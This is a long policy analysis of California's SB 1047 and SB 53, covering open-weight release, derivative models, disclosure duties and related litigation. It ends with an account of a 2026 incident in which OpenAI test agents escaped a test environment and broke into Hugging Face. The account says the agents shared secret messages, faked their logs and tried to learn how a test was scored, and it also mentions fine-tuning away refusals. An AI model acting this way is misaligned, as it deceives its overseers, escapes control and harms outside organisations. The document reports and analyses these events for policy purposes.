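Suppose Alder, the hypothetical open-weight developer, spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. Before training, it must write a protocol explaining how it will test the model and the versions others might make from it. Before release, it must assess the model, keep a record of the tests and add appropriate safeguards. Alder trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, then posts the weights.

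A stranger could download a released model's weights and fine-tune away its refusals, which Nobel and colleagues thought would cost less than $200. The stranger would have no duties under the bill, because fine-tuning a covered model made someone a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. An attacker could then use the altered model against a power grid and cause $600 million of damage.

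Alder's liability would depend largely on two questions. The first is whether its model materially enabled the attack. If the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, the damage would not count as a critical harm.

The other question is whether Alder took reasonable care before the release. A court would consider how good Alder's protocol was, whether Alder followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Tests of the model with its refusals intact would be weak evidence of care. Alder would have a better defence if it had tried hostile fine-tuning itself and found little danger, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later. If Alder lost, its penalty for a first violation could reach $15 million, not counting damages.

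If Alder's test had instead shown that the altered model was dangerous, the safest way to comply would have been to keep the weights private.

Birch, the hypothetical company with a hosted model, could comply more easily than Alder even if their models had the same abilities. The bill allowed developers to consider safeguards when they tested for risk, so Birch could count its filters and its power to close accounts, while Alder could count only protections that remained after users downloaded its model. Birch could also correct its model or shut it down if it discovered a problem.

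The bill demanded more caution before the release of open-weight models, but its incident-reporting duty would have given the state less information about them afterwards. That duty covered the model itself and any derivatives the developer controlled. A downloaded copy was a derivative outside Alder's control, so Alder probably would not have had to report the attack on the grid. Birch would have had to report the same attack if it came through its service.

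The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes the stranger's $200 version. The bill's supporters did not read it that way. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin explains that the original developer could be liable for a bad actor's version if the original model had materially enabled the harm. Alder could not have relied on the error anyway, because the stranger started from an unmodified copy and Alder had to consider fine-tuning in its tests.

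### The objections and the replies

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that developers could not responsibly certify some of the outcomes the bill required. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The bill then required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and they wanted to know what that meant, especially for derivative models.

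They also asked for a broader legal definition of an open-source model, one that would include models released with restrictions meant to keep their use safe and legal. They suggested the Open Source Initiative as an adviser. Two months later the initiative published a definition that excludes models with such restrictions.

The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, argued that the bill would unduly burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted by CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, called the restrictions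 a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying open-weight models.

Business groups made a similar argument. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) gave the example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. It compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

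Some of the best evidence for the critics came from an official analysis that favoured the bill. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power that made it a covered model. The committee estimated that OpenAI's models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A developer would have to answer for an enormous range of possible changes, and the committee wrote that "It is not clear that this is possible."

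Wiener answered the critics in an open letter to two prominent start-up investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He denied that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. The largest companies had also already promised to do the safety testing the bill required.

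This reply is convincing about lawsuits but less so about releases. Ordinary liability law mostly makes a company pay after harm occurs, while the bill would also have prohibited some releases in advance. Some supporters saw preventing those releases as the bill's purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped companies from releasing a model, that was "a sign that they should have been stopped".

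Understanding AI finds that reasoning sound for risks to human survival but weaker for ordinary cyberattacks. It was unclear whether a court would consider a model's benefits to defenders when deciding if a risk was unreasonable. With millions of dollars at stake, a company's lawyers would probably advise against releasing the weights.

### What the amendments changed for open developers

Wiener and the legislature changed the bill several times in response to openness advocates. The best-known dispute was over the shutdown duty, which critics called a kill switch. Until June, the duty covered copies on computers belonging to the developer or to operators of large computing clusters. It had a confusingly worded exception that seems to have been meant for openly licensed models. The Assembly committee then limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled.

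Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, pointed out on 2 August that the limit to models controlled by a developer applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. Nine days later, Wiener wrote to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a developer had no shutdown duty once it had open-sourced a model. The final text resolved this by adding the words "controlled by a developer" to the entry for the covered model.

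Brookings lists the scope of the kill switch among four subjects that opponents misrepresented, though the earlier drafts gave opponents some basis for concern. Even the final bill required cluster operators to be able to shut down the computers of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, including computers that were only running one. A large company running an open-weight model on rented machines could still have been cut off by the cluster operator, but not by the model's developer.

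The legislature also kept revising when someone who fine-tuned a model became responsible for it. According to Brookings, the May version let a developer alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. By early June, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in August Wiener added the minimum cost of $10 million, which no state agency could lower.

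Calvin explains that under the $10 million minimum, people who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations. This protected most start-ups and researchers who adapt open models. It gave little protection to a company deciding whether to release one, because the bill did not make anyone else responsible for cheap modifications, including those that remove safeguards.

Other August amendments helped the original developer more. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in liability law, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also made clear that a developer was responsible only for harm its own model had caused or materially enabled. An open-weight developer would have faced less legal risk under the final bill than under the version Mozilla criticised. It would still have had to consider what other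 people might do with its model.

### Whether opponents attacked the disclosure duties

Until Wiener amended the bill in August, it would have had developers send their protocols and audit reports to a new state office. His amendments dropped the office and required developers to publish redacted versions instead. Opponents who wrote letters in early August were therefore commenting on audits and reports to the state, and only those who wrote later could comment on publication.

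The clearest evidence is one of those later letters, in which Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, urged the state Assembly's speaker on 19 August not to pass the bill. They called the new public reporting requirements "a positive change" that would improve transparency, and they supported the whistleblower protections. But they objected that the bill would push developers towards closed models and had too little evidence behind it.

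| Opponent | On the disclosure duties | On the control duties |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Opposed sworn risk statements; criticised audits and weak confidentiality | Opposed the kill switch and the coverage of derivatives |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Supported whistleblower protection | Opposed liability for misuse and the kill switch |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 8 August | No objection to audits or incident reports | Opposed certifying outcomes, especially for derivatives |
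| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Praised public reporting and whistleblower protection | Opposed restrictions on releasing derivatives |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 23 August | No objection to publication, audits or incident reports | Opposed liability for other people's versions and the kill switch |

Andreessen Horowitz was the exception in opposing the bill's disclosure requirements. Company officers would have had to sign the yearly risk statement under penalty of perjury. The firm expected lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. It also argued that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and that competitors could obtain confidential reports through a public records request. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, and the final bill exempted protocols and audit reports held by the attorney general from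 the public records law. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which it believed the bill would eventually cover, so it had a financial reason to oppose the disclosure requirements as well as the liability.

The other letters suggest that a bill with only the disclosure duties would have met much less resistance from openness advocates in 2024, though some might still have opposed it. The AI Alliance later opposed New York's RAISE Act, a bill on advanced AI models, criticising both its liability for downstream uses and its transparency requirements, which it called vague and overly broad.

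### The governor's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

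In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-source models, derivatives, the shutdown duty or the publication of safety protocols. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." The veto protected open-weight developers from the bill, but he did not give their objections as his reasons for it. A law that covered smaller models according to their risk could affect more of these developers than SB 1047 would have, because few could afford to train a model above the bill's $100 million threshold.

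The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May depended less on model size, because it also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Understanding AI reports that, after heavy criticism, Wiener dropped this provision and added the $100 million minimum. The change reassured smaller developers but left the bill more open to the governor's objection.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

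## What California's SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

SB 53 keeps much of SB 1047's disclosure requirements and drops the duties that depended on controlling a model after release. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk tests, whether or not they release a model's weights publicly. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

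### From voluntary promises to a law

Before SB 53, American developers published safety information mostly because they had chosen or promised to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes several sets of promises. The Biden administration and the G7 countries obtained commitments from companies to release transparency reports. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for public transparency and for more detailed disclosure to trusted parties such as the developers' home governments.

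Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that made such commitments. Nobody could fine them for breaking those commitments, and companies that had made none could disclose nothing. The legislature states in SB 53's opening findings that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

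The California report came from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would harm academic AI. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The group argued that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so they should have to disclose what they know, and outsiders should be able to check it.

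The experts supported this with examples from other industries. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. ExxonMobil's researchers accurately predicted global warming while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. In both cases, the public lacked information that a company had learned about its own product, which is the kind of information safety advocates want from AI developers.

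Bommasani and colleagues also write that openness and transparency "are not the same" but are related. Open weights allow deeper inspection, and open-weight developers disclosed more on average in the 2024 transparency index. The experts add that releasing a model does not guarantee further disclosure, as the 2025 index later confirmed.

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the transparency duties in July, three weeks after the experts reported. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the state Senate passed it 29 to 8.

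### Which models and companies the law covers

The enacted text of SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but also required a minimum cost of $100 million.

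A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts thought only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the threshold. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report.

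The threshold excludes some models that matter in the debate over open weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a standard training precision. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, training would have used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. SB 53 would therefore not have required OpenAI to report its tests of the model.

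Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether the law covers a particular model, because developers do not have to publish how much computing power they used. Each year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

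### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The public sees some of the required information, while other parts go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Basic report with each new model | All frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
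| Summary of risk tests and results with each new model | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities or company managers |

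These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

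The safety framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, and decides whether its protections are good enough for release or for extensive internal use. It must also cover outside evaluators, security, incident response, internal governance and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The law lets the company choose its own tests, thresholds and protections, but the company must follow what it publishes.

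A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

A frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards may have little extra to write.

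SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement addresses METR's worry that a model can be dangerous before its release. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and outside researchers cannot request them.

The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

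- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

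Only the last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state does not have to review their reports. Singer and Phillips-Robins think the high threshold for reporting reduces the burden on companies but could leave governments with too little information to prevent later harms.

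The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

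Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, but no state office routinely compares it with the published one. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

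Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a frontier developer counts as large. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this provision.

### How the law treats open release

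None of the act's duties mention open-source or open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights therefore counts as deployment and requires the same report as offering a model through a website. Sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company can give a tester such as SecureBio early access without publishing a report first.

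The framework must describe how a large developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. Because this requirement covers only unreleased weights, open-weight developers don't have to explain how they prevent people from copying weights they have already published. They still have to describe their security before release, when a theft would deprive them of the choice of whether to publish.

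SB 53 as enacted does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. It also omits an earlier version's requirement that large developers disclose whether they could fully do so. The July edition of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the disclosure requirement would have applied only to models under the developer's control, since nobody can recall open weights.

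SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care over modified copies of a model. Anyone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power has no duties under SB 53, because a frontier developer is defined as one that itself uses enough computing power to pass the threshold. The law also does not prohibit releasing a model that did badly in its tests.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models but does not specify whether this includes versions modified by others. Trade groups argued in July that developers could not report on systems they did not control. In September they asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but the legislature did not add that language.

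In practice, the reporting duty may depend more on what the developer knows. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never learns of an attack has nothing to report. The July version required an incident-monitoring plan only for models the developer controlled. The enacted version has no such limit, so open-weight developers must also describe how they identify incidents. The act sets no standard for how thoroughly they must look.

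### The law applied to three kinds of developer

Alder and Birch are hypothetical companies that each earn more than $500 million a year and train a model above the threshold. Alder publishes its model's weights, while Birch keeps them private. The table compares both companies with a smaller developer whose model is also above the threshold, and with a company of any size or nationality whose models are all below it.

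| | Birch (large, closed) | Alder (large, open-weight) | Smaller developer above 10²⁶ FLOP | Any developer below 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts and risk results | Basic facts and risk results | Basic facts | Not required |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
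| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Permission needed to release weights | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million | None | None |

Birch already publishes 200 pages of tests, so its routine would change little. The main difference is that it could face a fine for ignoring its own framework. It would also have to tell the state about risks from models that it uses internally but has not released.

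Alder would have to change much more, because it has published nothing about safety. It would need a framework and would have to summarise the results of its risk assessments when it posted the weights. A researcher who downloaded the model could then learn whether Alder had released it despite seeing a worrying result.

However, the duty covers only assessments that Alder carries out under its framework, which Alder writes itself. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from deploying a model, and for Alder, deployment means letting strangers modify the model. A serious assessment should therefore include hostile fine-tuning, but the act doesn't specifically require this, and Alder could try to comply by testing only the model's original safeguards.

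Reporting under SB 53 might reveal little about what happens after a model's release. In the earlier example, an attacker used a modified copy of Alder's model to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid. If nobody was killed or injured, the attack would probably not be a critical safety incident, because the damage is below $1 billion. Even with greater damage, it might not count if the attacker directed the model throughout, because the act covers cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. Birch would not have to report the same attack if the attacker used its service, although its logs would make the attack easier to discover.

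A smaller developer above the compute threshold could publish its weights with a page of basic facts and no test results. A start-up could be in this position if it raised enough investment to train a very large model before it had much revenue. The California report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model.

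The definitions do not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese developer above both thresholds would count as a large frontier developer, although California might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the state. DeepSeek's latest models were below the compute threshold in October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. They point out that US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. The law therefore requires the least disclosure about some of the downloadable models that safety advocates worry about.

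### What openness advocates gained

Openness advocates got a law that lets developers decide whether to release a model without the state's approval. SB 53 also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. The fear that lawyers would advise against publishing weights was reasonable under SB 1047 but has much less basis under SB 53. A large developer might still hesitate to release a model if it had to publish bad test results on the same day.

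They also gained a plan for CalCompute, a state-owned cloud cluster that would preferably be at the University of California. In his press release, Wiener promises free and low-cost computing for start-ups and academics. The cluster could help researchers who have open weights but lack the hardware to run or retrain the models.

CalCompute is only a plan so far. The act creates a 14-member consortium, including academics, labour representatives and technology experts, to design the cluster and estimate its cost. The state must submit the design to the legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them, and building the cluster would need a further decision.

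The act does not require any developer to release weights, training data or code. It also leaves out some measures the experts had recommended, which would have helped outsiders study models even when developers did not release these components. These include a safe harbour for independent researchers and reporting by the websites that host models, which could count downloads. Hugging Face could supply download counts for thousands of open models, which would give safety advocates a rough idea of how widely a risky model had spread.

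### AB 2013 and the fight over training data

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, comes closer to what openness advocates want. Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The duty applies to systems released since the start of 2022, according to the digest of existing law in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It applies regardless of the developer's revenue or how much computing power the developer used, so AB 2013 covers many models that SB 53 does not.

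The summaries are not very detailed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of their drawings. A summary may name the source of a dataset and when xAI collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The Open Source AI Definition requires a much fuller description.

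xAI, which tied for the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires a summary of training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its datasets and how it uses them are valuable because competitors do not know them. It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

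Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or its other claims, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November.

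The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government restrictions, took California's side. Its brief, summarised in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about generative AI and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. Other developers have been less hostile than xAI. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, reports in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

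The outcome could also affect SB 53, because both laws make companies publish statements about their products. Bommasani and colleagues had advised that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A list of data sources fits that description fairly well, but an assessment of catastrophic risk involves more judgment, so a company might have a stronger free-speech argument against SB 53. Its trade-secret argument would be weaker, because SB 53 expressly lets companies redact trade secrets.

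### What the late amendments removed

SB 53 was a stronger safety disclosure bill in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added several requirements that month, and Wiener removed or weakened many of them in early September. The September edition of the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the main changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

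| | July 2025 version, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of weights | Reportable with or without harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |
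| Outside evaluators | Their access, independence and any limits on what they could say | The extent of their involvement |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing incident risk |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The loss of detail about outside evaluators matters because developers can restrict the evaluators' work. METR, for example, disclosed the limits that OpenAI had placed on its review of gpt-oss. Under the enacted law, a developer could report that an outside organisation had tested its model without mentioning that the testers had only a few days or could not publish their findings.

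Contractors also lost protection under the act, including some of the people best placed to notice a problem. The committee mentions auditors and people hired to attack a model in tests. A contract tester who found that a company had misreported a result would have less protection than an employee who found the same thing.

The arguments for and against removing public reports on internal use are more evenly balanced. A company's description of how its unreleased model might evade oversight could help an attacker, and trade groups worried that criminals or foreign governments would steal even the confidential summaries. But companies could have redacted the sensitive details from a public version. Without one, independent researchers cannot judge whether a company takes these risks seriously.

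### Supporters and opponents

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted in the July analysis, Secure AI Project and its allies argued that it asked little of large companies compared with what they were already doing voluntarily, and imposed nothing on smaller ones. (At that stage the bill covered only large developers.)

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic already publishes long system cards, so it also benefits when its rivals must do something similar.

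Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation after Newsom signed it. The company had released more prominent open-weight models than any other American developer, so its reaction is some evidence that the law did not threaten open release. But the reaction was a single sentence from a spokesperson, and it came after lobbying had narrowed the bill.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress argued in July that attackers could exploit the weaknesses disclosed in transparency reports, and that even a description of a redaction might expose sensitive information. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups would have accepted the bill with further changes. In September they objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and wanted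 at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

The trade groups also argued that the law's coverage should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue. Their point is sound, and the California report supports it. But a law based on risk could have covered more small open-weight developers, as could a law that addressed Newsom's similar objection to SB 1047.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz had all criticised SB 1047. None of them appears among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 53 in the September analysis. Their absence fits the evidence from 2024 that most openness advocates objected to control over released models much more than to safety disclosure. It does not show that they approved of the bill, and organisations can lobby without registering a position with a committee. The University of California, the likely home of CalCompute,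 registered its support.

### A law that trusts more than it verifies

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep the commitments they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued this in November 2025 while opposing proposals to use the law as a national standard. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which would probably catch only fairly obvious violations.

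ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard of safety. In its view, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Under SB 53, a company that finds a severe danger in a model already in use has to reduce the danger only if its own framework commits it to do so. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

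Disclosure was only half of the "trust but verify" proposal. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency often needs separate means of verification, partly because developers do not fully understand their own models' risks. The Assembly committee made the same point in July, comparing a company that assesses its own compliance to a student who grades their own exam.

There were few qualified AI auditors and no settled standards for them to apply, so requiring audits immediately might have produced expensive documents of little value. The committee therefore chose to delay the requirement until 2030, which would have given the auditing industry four years to develop. Removing the requirement altogether also removed a reason to build up auditing expertise.

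Open weights can partly make up for the missing audits, because outside researchers can check Alder's published results on the model itself, much as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Under SB 53, a large open-weight developer would therefore give the public more ways to check its safety claims than a large closed one.

But the public couldn't tell from the weights or the published report whether Alder had followed its own procedures, such as reviewing the test results before deciding to release the model. Without an auditor, the public would probably find out only if an employee came forward or the attorney general investigated.

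## SB 53 in its first year: the Hugging Face break-in and later state laws

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without instructions from anyone at OpenAI. METR had warned a year earlier that an unreleased model might act against its developer's wishes inside the company, and safety advocates wanted incident reporting for events like this one. But the state office that receives the reports concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it.

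### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and of a more capable, unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

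OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. That account appears in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed in November. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

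| When (2026) | Who learned, and from whom | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Something irregular was happening | Mission Local |
| July | OpenAI, from Hugging Face | Hugging Face had come under attack days earlier | California Attorney General |
| 21 July | The public, from OpenAI | OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face | Boone |
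| After 21 July | The public, from Anthropic and Meta | Their AI systems had also entered other organisations' systems without permission | Mission Local |
| 10 August | State lawmakers, from the Office of Emergency Services | The break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold | Mission Local |
| 26 August | The public, from OpenAI | The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Xinhua |
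| Late August | The public, from METR and Redwood Research | How many agents took part and how they behaved | Mission Local |
| Early September | The public, from Reuters | Agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May | Mission Local |
| 16 November | The public, from California's attorney general | OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, but had disclosed only 27 | Xinhua |

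METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI gave them access, and Hugging Face could not have learned most of what they found from its own systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face thought the intruders wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

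The investigators told the public much less about how OpenAI had behaved. OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, praised the investigators' work but told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

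Other states' officials knew little more than the public did. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. City & State PA reports that they based this on "facts already in the public record". Pennsylvania's Attorney General, a member of the coalition, described its aim in the title of a press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

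### Why the state said no report was due

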